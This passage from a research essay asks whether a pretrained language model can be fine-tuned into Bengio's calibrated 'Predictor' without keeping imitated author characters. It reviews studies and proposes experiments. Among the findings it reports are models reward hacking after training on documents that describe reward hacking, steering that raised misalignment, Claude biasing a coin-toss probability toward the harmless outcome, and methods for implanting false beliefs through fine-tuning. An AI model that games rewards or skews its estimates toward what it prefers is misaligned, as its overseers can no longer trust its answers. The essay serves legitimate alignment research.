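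Removing a character after training proved difficult in Nadaf's experiments. When he removed the reckless directions from a misaligned model's activations as it wrote, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. He also edited the weights to stop them from producing those directions, but the edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as the unedited one. When he searched for the reckless directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. A trigger prompt could also bring the problem back. All his weight edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, so another method might work better.

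Steering a model away from a bad character during training can backfire. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think the training compensated for the steering. That compensation would presumably have remained after the steering stopped. They ran each condition only once.

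A tendency from pretraining may be harder to remove than one added by a short fine-tuning run. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI increased misalignment, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. Because the researchers controlled the pretraining data, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison between finished models from different companies. However, the experiment varied what the documents described, and the habits of the people who write ordinary text might persist more or less than these effects did.

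There is also evidence that later training can build new abilities. Marks and colleagues mention experiments in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. But they also mention that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that the models relied heavily on abilities they already had. Marks and colleagues expect reuse to be common because adapting an existing ability is usually easier than building a new one, but they think much more post-training could weaken this tendency.

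Two of their examples from Anthropic's Claude models show how far the effects of post-training extend beyond the format used in training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model might, instead of answering. Training on a very large number of conversations had not removed this older behaviour.

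The other example is especially relevant to a Predictor because it involves a probability. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin. On heads, the user would give the assistant a simple probability problem, and on tails, the user would ask it to plan how to poison a city's water. The next word should be "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, but the model gave "heads" 88% and "tails" 1%. The same bias toward the harmless task appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each. The base model usually gave both outcomes about 50%.

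Here post-training had biased an estimate towards what the assistant character would like to happen. The analogy with a guardrail is imperfect, because the model was continuing a text and not reporting a calibrated forecast. But a guardrail with this bias would be dangerous, because it would underestimate the probability of outcomes that its inherited character disliked or preferred to ignore. This is a reason to start from a base model, in addition to better calibration.

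### From assistants to a Predictor

None of these character experiments trained a network to return the probability that a statement is true. The models wrote text both before and after fine-tuning, so the ability to play a character remained useful. Hu and colleagues trained posterior samplers, but mostly to match a pretrained model's own probabilities, so continued imitation would not have counted as an error.

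Fine-tuning on a new objective could reduce the imitation of authors. Marks and colleagues suggest that models may become less like characters when adapting a character is no longer an easy way to do well in training. Although a single number between 0 and 1 looks very different from an assistant's reply, people also state probabilities, and a base model has read forecasters, doctors and bookmakers. Imitating a good forecaster would be an easy way to reduce the loss early in fine-tuning, and further training would have to improve on it.

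The length of training also limits the comparison. If an example contains 500 tokens on average, the 6,000 examples in a typical experiment on emergent misalignment amount to 3 million tokens. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Predictor on 20 billion tokens would use more than 6,000 times as much data, so habits that survive those experiments might not survive the Predictor's training. The experiments on OLMo-3 and those of Tice and colleagues are more informative here because they include the stages of post-training that turn a base model into an assistant.

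Contextualized data would keep rewarding the network for modelling authors, so the character representations would almost certainly survive. Training would penalize their influence on factual answers mostly where other evidence can show that the answers are wrong. A short training run would therefore most likely produce a Predictor that answers well in familiar subjects but still imitates some author in others. We cannot estimate from experiments on chat assistants how often this would happen or how much training would be needed to prevent it.

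### A test of erasure

The simulated world of invented diseases could separate the routes by which imitation enters and also show how long imitation lasts. Each disease would now have a drug, a manufacturer that profits from good news about the drug, and a rival that profits from bad news about it. Both companies would write reports that are sometimes slanted.

The experimenters would train one group of Predictors from random weights and another from a language model pretrained on ordinary text and on the raw reports. Both groups would have the same network design and train on the same contextualized data with the same objective. The experimenters should compare the groups at the same loss, because a pretrained network will improve faster at first. They could also start some Predictors from earlier pretraining checkpoints, to see whether more practice at imitation leaves a stronger trace.

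A network with a billion parameters would be large enough for a first attempt. By the earlier cost formula, training it from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with four explanations per record, would take about 10²² operations and cost about $15,000, so ten random starts would cost about $150,000. The experimenters would save checkpoints after 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of training and make three measurements at each.

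To measure the influence of characters, they would find the direction that distinguishes the manufacturer's spokesperson from an independent inspector, using identical text for both as Nadaf did. They would then add this direction while asking about two statements, "The spokesperson would call the drug safe" and "The drug is safe". Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a convenient scale for comparing the changes:

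$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{change in the log-odds that the drug is safe}}{\text{change in the log-odds that the spokesperson would call it safe}}$$

If steering raises the probability of the spokesperson's claim from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the drug is safe from 0.30 to 0.31, the leakage is about 0.02. If the probability that the drug is safe rises to 0.60 instead, the leakage is 0.57. Steering in a random direction by the same amount would show how much movement to expect from any disturbance.

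The second measurement is recovery. The experimenters would retrain a copy of each Predictor on a few of the manufacturer's raw reports and count how many examples it took before its factual answers began to favour the manufacturer. If the pretrained group needed 100 examples and the random group 10,000, the old habit probably survived, unless pretrained networks simply learn everything faster. To check for this, the experimenters would also train both groups on a control task that neither has seen, such as sorting the reports by an arbitrary code. The pretrained group's advantage would point to a surviving habit only if it were much larger on the manufacturer's reports than on the control task.

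Finally, they would look for errors that serve a writer's interests. Let Q be the Predictor's answer to a question and P the correct posterior, calculated from the simulation, and let s be +1 if the author of the report would gain from readers accepting the statement and −1 if the author would gain from their rejecting it. Averaged over n questions, the lean is

$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \left( \ln\frac{Q_i}{1-Q_i} - \ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} \right)$$

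For example, after reading the manufacturer's report, a Predictor might give "The drug is safe" a probability of 0.7 when the posterior is 0.6. It might give "The drug damaged this patient's liver" a probability of 0.2 when the posterior is 0.3. The errors have opposite signs, but both favour the manufacturer, and B for the two is 0.49. Unrelated errors would mostly cancel. If they had a typical size of 1 on this scale, 400 independent questions would reduce the uncertainty in B to about 0.05, so a lean of 0.2 would be easy to detect. The safety theorem also requires consistent errors of this kind to be rare.

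Half of the questions should be about diseases for which the fine-tuning data contain no verified facts. Some questions should also appear in unusual contexts, such as an emotional plea or a long sales pitch, because suppressed behaviour may return there first.

| Measurement | If fine-tuning has erased the habit | If fine-tuning has only suppressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from the spokesperson's direction | About the same in both groups | Higher in the pretrained group |
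| Recovery after brief retraining | Equally slow in both groups, allowing for general learning speed | Much faster in the pretrained group |
| Lean towards the author's interests | About the same in both groups, including on unfamiliar diseases | Small on familiar diseases, larger in the pretrained group on unfamiliar ones |

Leakage and lean might match the random group's even though recovery was fast. In that case, the habit would still be in the weights but would not affect the answers. Such a Predictor might be a good guardrail while its weights stayed fixed. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, as currently designed, the system would need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations into its weights. Developers would have to repeat the tests after every update, since a small batch of one-sided reports might be enough to revive the habit.

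## Whether a model can learn late to separate what is said from what is true

To stop answering as an author would, a Predictor must distinguish questions about the world from questions about what people say. Scientist AI marks this distinction in how a question is written. A network trained from scratch on contextualized data is trained on these marks from its first step, while a pretrained model gets them only in fine-tuning. If that model is trained on 2 trillion tokens of raw text and then 20 billion tokens of contextualized text, its training includes a hundred unmarked tokens for every marked one. In the unmarked text, "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round" both appear as plain sentences, with no mark to show whether either is a fact or only something somebody wrote.

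### How factual syntax is supposed to spread

Bengio and colleagues' safety paper requires the Explainer to propose "x is true" as an explanation whenever someone asserts x (Requirement 4.6). They rely on this requirement for subjects with few verified facts, such as a minister's reasons for resigning.

A simplified calculation shows how this teaches the network something about x. Let p be the Predictor's probability that x is true, a the probability that the speaker would assert x if it were true, and b the probability that the speaker would assert it if it were false. The probability of the record is then

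$$P(\text{record}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Training raises the probability of the record, and the slope of that probability with respect to p is a − b. A claim from someone who tends to be right (a > b) therefore raises p, while a claim from someone who would make it whether or not it was true (a = b) leaves p unchanged. This gives the network a training signal about x even in a subject with no verified facts. Ordinary training on the observed statements would not provide that signal.

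However, the formula does not determine what "x is true" means. With p = 0.8, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the record has a probability of 0.42. A network that treats "x is true" as "x is false" would have p = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, and would give the record the same probability, so reports of speech alone cannot distinguish the two networks. Verified facts distinguish them only in the subjects those facts cover, so Bengio and colleagues need two assumptions to extend the meaning to other subjects.

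Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining the records, though they may also include variables for what people say. One reason is that the world causes most beliefs, and beliefs cause speech. Another is that a single fact can explain claims in many different contexts. Facts also constrain each other. If a lake was frozen solid on 3 January, nobody sailed across it that day. But one villager can say that it was frozen and another that she sailed across it, and a record of what each said can be accurate.

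Bengio and colleagues add that a network with a deviant reading of a statement would need a longer description of its meanings, which the prior penalizes. A small amount of data can outweigh this penalty. If reading "x is true" as "experts accept x" takes 50 extra bits, its prior falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Fifty independent records that are each twice as probable under the deviant reading cancel that, and a training set contains billions of records. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on which reading predicts the data better, so the problem remains for subjects that people have talked about but not measured.

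Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning that it does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data do. A Predictor with semantic coverage can still be uncertain about what a question means. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.1 on the intended reading and 0.9 on the reading "experts accept it". If it assigns the two readings equal probability, it should answer 0.5, which is cautious but not very useful.

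Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that existing language models handle meaning well and that language is compositional, so a network that understands both factual syntax and a sentence about a minister should be able to combine them. They concede that skill with language does not guarantee that a network will give factual syntax its intended meaning. The language models they cite learned from unmarked text, which evidently does not prevent a network from learning what sentences mean. The risk in adding marks late is therefore that the network associates the mark with the wrong thing.

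### What a pretrained model might make of the marks

English distinguishes what is said from what is true in many ways. "The witness knew that the door was locked" implies that the door was locked, while "The witness claimed that the door was locked" does not. A pretrained model has been trained on many corrections, court reports and fact-checks that depend on this difference. It would therefore start with roughly the right meaning of "is true" in every subject and would be very unlikely to get it backwards. A network with random weights has to learn the meaning from the verified facts and generalize it to subjects like politics or history.

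But a pretrained model may also treat factual syntax as one more style of writing. It has already learned the sober, exact register of proofs, measurements and program outputs, so it might treat the syntax as a sign that a careful person is writing, and repeat mistakes that careful people share. A network trained from scratch could learn the same association, because its data also include what careful people said, but it would not have learned it before the first batch.

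An even simpler shortcut is for the network to answer 0.99 to anything in factual syntax. This would predict the factual records in the dataset very well, because they are all true by definition. The forced latent variables counteract this, because many of the claims they express should get a low probability. Training on negated statements also helps, provided that some of them are true, such as "91 is not a prime number". Otherwise the network might learn only that statements containing "not" are false.

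### Marks from the first token and marks added late

The most direct comparison of early and late marking concerns the quality of text rather than its truth. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line of code in the training data. The network still learned from the bad text, but learned to associate it with the "bad" label. After training, the researchers prompted the network with the "good" label. This resembles contextualization, which also keeps unreliable text and marks its status.

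The networks had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Training with labels from the start reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and left performance on most other tasks about the same. Other networks trained without labels for the first 50% or 90% of the data and received feedback only after that. In the test for leaks of personal information, the network with labels throughout produced 0.0013 leaks per character. The best late-feedback networks produced 0.0018 with feedback for the last half of training and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. An adversary searching for prompts that caused leaks needed ten rounds to make the network with labels throughout leak as much as a late-feedback network did after one round.

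This counts against late marking, but the late networks were also trained on less marked text, about 1.7 billion or 0.3 billion tokens instead of 3.3 billion. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback. They also mention later work on Google's PaLM 2 that reduced toxicity with labels on only a fraction of the pretraining data, so a network may not need marks on all of its training text.

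Introducing labels late also caused a temporary drop in both alignment and capabilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that the drop occurred over the first 100 million tokens after the labels appeared. That is a third of the shortest fine-tuning run but only 0.5% of a run of 20 billion tokens. A Predictor might avoid some of this drop if factual syntax used ordinary English words, which the model already knows, instead of new symbols.

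A larger experiment gave a more mixed result. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and scattered a warning tag through harmful text. They introduced these measures at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and trained one network only on safe text.

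The researchers also used the tag to steer the finished network. They generated ten continuations at once and repeatedly discarded the half after which the network assigned the tag the highest probability. Of the things they measured, this steering is closest to what a Predictor does, because it uses the network's own probability that a mark applies.

| Measurement | Best starting point for the marks and other measures |
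|---|---|
| Safety with ordinary sampling | After 20% or 60% of training |
| Safety with ordinary sampling, after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | After about 20% |
| Safety with steering by the tag | From the start |
| Safety with steering by the tag, against optimized attack prompts | After 20% or 60% |
| Separation of safe and harmful text in the activations | From the start |

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) oversimplifies this work by citing it as evidence that earlier interventions make models more robust. Early tags gave the clearest internal distinction and the best steering, but they did not give the best results against attacks or with ordinary sampling. Before any instruction tuning, the network trained only on safe text was the least safe of all with ordinary sampling. This supports marking unreliable text in the data rather than deleting it.

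The experiment also tested late marking under easier conditions than Scientist AI would. Until the tags appeared, the late networks were trained only on safe text, so they had no unmarked harmful text to reinterpret, whereas a pretrained language model has been trained on a great many unmarked falsehoods. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, while 1% of the total would have left 6 billion.

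Marking the source of a text, as contextualization does, can speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out so that the model could also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%.

But training with metadata can also weaken a skill that a Predictor needs. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the idea on artificial languages with known hidden structure. Networks trained with metadata were worse at inferring the structure from short prompts than networks trained without it. With longer prompts, the metadata-trained networks inferred the structure equally well and did better on the task itself.

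A model trained on raw text has had to infer from a few words what kind of person is writing. A Predictor that always receives the author, venue and date gets less practice at this and might do badly with an anonymous letter. This is an advantage of marking late, though developers who train from scratch could get some of it by omitting the source from some records.

### Claims that a model takes up from documents

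Contextualization assumes that a network can learn "A said x" without coming to treat x as true. Fine-tuning experiments show that documents can readily change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to accept false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 generated documents that presented it as true with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

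One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). The researchers tested whether the model applied this claim when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It generally relied on claims of this kind. They also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, but this reduced its acceptance of the claims only slightly.

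When they instead put a false claim in the prompt, with no training, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged, and its activations differed from those for facts learned in pretraining. The model seems to have treated a claim as fact more readily when it came from fine-tuning than when it came from the prompt. A Predictor would receive contextualized records through training, where the separation between what is said and what is true is evidently weaker.

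Every generated document also began with a tag. The tag and the ordinary web pages together kept the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still relied on the claim when it was relevant. This tag was neutral, however, and the documents endorsed their claims. A tag that identifies who made a claim gives the network much more information.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. A Predictor whose answers depended this way on the form of the question would be unreliable, even if one of the answers was right. The model's existing knowledge gave it some protection against an absurd claim. A Predictor most needs to resist plausible errors, though, and existing knowledge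 gave much less protection against those, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

Raw text may also teach a model which sources to trust, a possibility that *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) investigates. According to Slocum and colleagues, research so far suggests that when training documents conflict, models favour either sources that look trustworthy or the claim that appears more often. A late-marked Predictor would benefit from favouring trustworthy-looking sources, but would have to stop favouring claims because they appear more often.

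Models can even learn fiction as fact. Researchers at Anthropic noticed that an early version of one of their models sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company from a fictional scenario they had written for an experiment.

Training on documents can change how a model behaves as well as what it answers. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations, but they could make such cheating more or less frequent, depending on what they described. Tice and colleagues found related effects when they added documents about AI systems during pretraining, with little loss of general capability. A network can therefore adopt behaviour that its training documents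 describe but do not demonstrate, at least when they describe systems like the network itself.

But a model doesn't automatically adopt what its training documents say. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, where cheating earned reward. The researchers hoped that a model with this view of cheating would not become misaligned in other ways, but the documents did not prevent this.

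Starting from a pretrained model also creates a difficulty that a random start avoids, because some verified facts will contradict what the language model learned earlier. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that the model then cannot distinguish a true correction from a falsehood. In the experiments, training on false facts could make models misaligned. The paper compares two ways of presenting the false outcome for 12 facts on which the original model strongly preferred the true one. One dataset instructs the model to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it is false. The other describes a coherent world in which the false outcome happened. The bare instruction caused misalignment, and the coherent story caused a different amount.

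This is a reason to present corrections to a late-marked Predictor together with their evidence. If the new data include the measurements that overturned an old belief, the network can model the correction as the result of a change in the evidence, and should be less likely to model it as coming from a speaker who says things he knows to be false.

### A result that would show late marking is enough

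The best sign so far that fine-tuning can teach a new mark comes from an attempt to make models accept falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many invented facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. The aim was for the model to treat any new claim inside the tag as something it had learned in pretraining. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training the model on each fact separately, and on others it fell short. The share of tagged claims that the model accepted kept rising as the number of facts in the training data grew.

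So a mark first introduced in fine-tuning can generalize to claims the model has never seen, and it works better when the training examples are more varied. However, a Predictor must learn a subtler distinction between verified records, which it should accept, and questions written in the same factual syntax, which it should judge on the evidence. A mark that only made it accept statements would teach it the shortcut of answering 0.99 to everything.

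To test late marking properly, researchers would have to separate the timing of the marks from their amount, which Korbak and colleagues did not do. They could train three groups of billion-parameter networks, each network on 100 billion tokens. The text would come from the simulated world of invented diseases, so the researchers would know which claims are true. The first group would read only contextualized text. The second would read 90 billion tokens of raw text, false claims included, and then 10 billion contextualized tokens. The third would read the same text as the second, but mixed together from the start. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from timing, and any difference between the first and third would come mostly from the amount of marked text.

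The paired questions about fact and speech would work here too. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and subjects that appear in the training data mostly through reported speech. The researchers should vary the style of the surrounding text too, to check whether the network treats the mark as a sign of style. Suppose a manufacturer falsely claims that its drug cures a fever. The table gives invented answers from two Predictors when the preceding text is about an unrelated subject and contains no evidence about the drug.

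| Question | Style of the preceding text | Predictor that learned the distinction | Predictor that learned a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the drug cure the fever? | Laboratory report | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Does the drug cure the fever? | Sales brochure | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Did the manufacturer claim that it does? | Laboratory report | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Did the manufacturer claim that it does? | Sales brochure | 0.95 | 0.95 |

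Late marking would be enough, at this scale, if the second group did as well as the other two on subjects without verified facts and its answers depended no more on style than theirs did. A reasonable limit for the difference in Brier score would be 0.01. If the scores of two groups typically differ by 0.2 on a single question, 6,400 independent questions reduce the uncertainty in the average difference to 0.0025, which is enough to check that limit. Each group would need several networks to rule out luck in the training runs. The distinction should also survive further training on something harmless, such as mathematics problems, since Sam and colleagues found the clearest effects of timing after that kind of training.

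If the second group did worse, the researchers could repeat the experiment with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion contextualized tokens. If the gap shrank towards zero, a developer could make up for a late start with more fine-tuning. If it levelled off above zero, the raw text would have left something in the network that the marks do not correct, and the Predictor would need the marks from the beginning of training.
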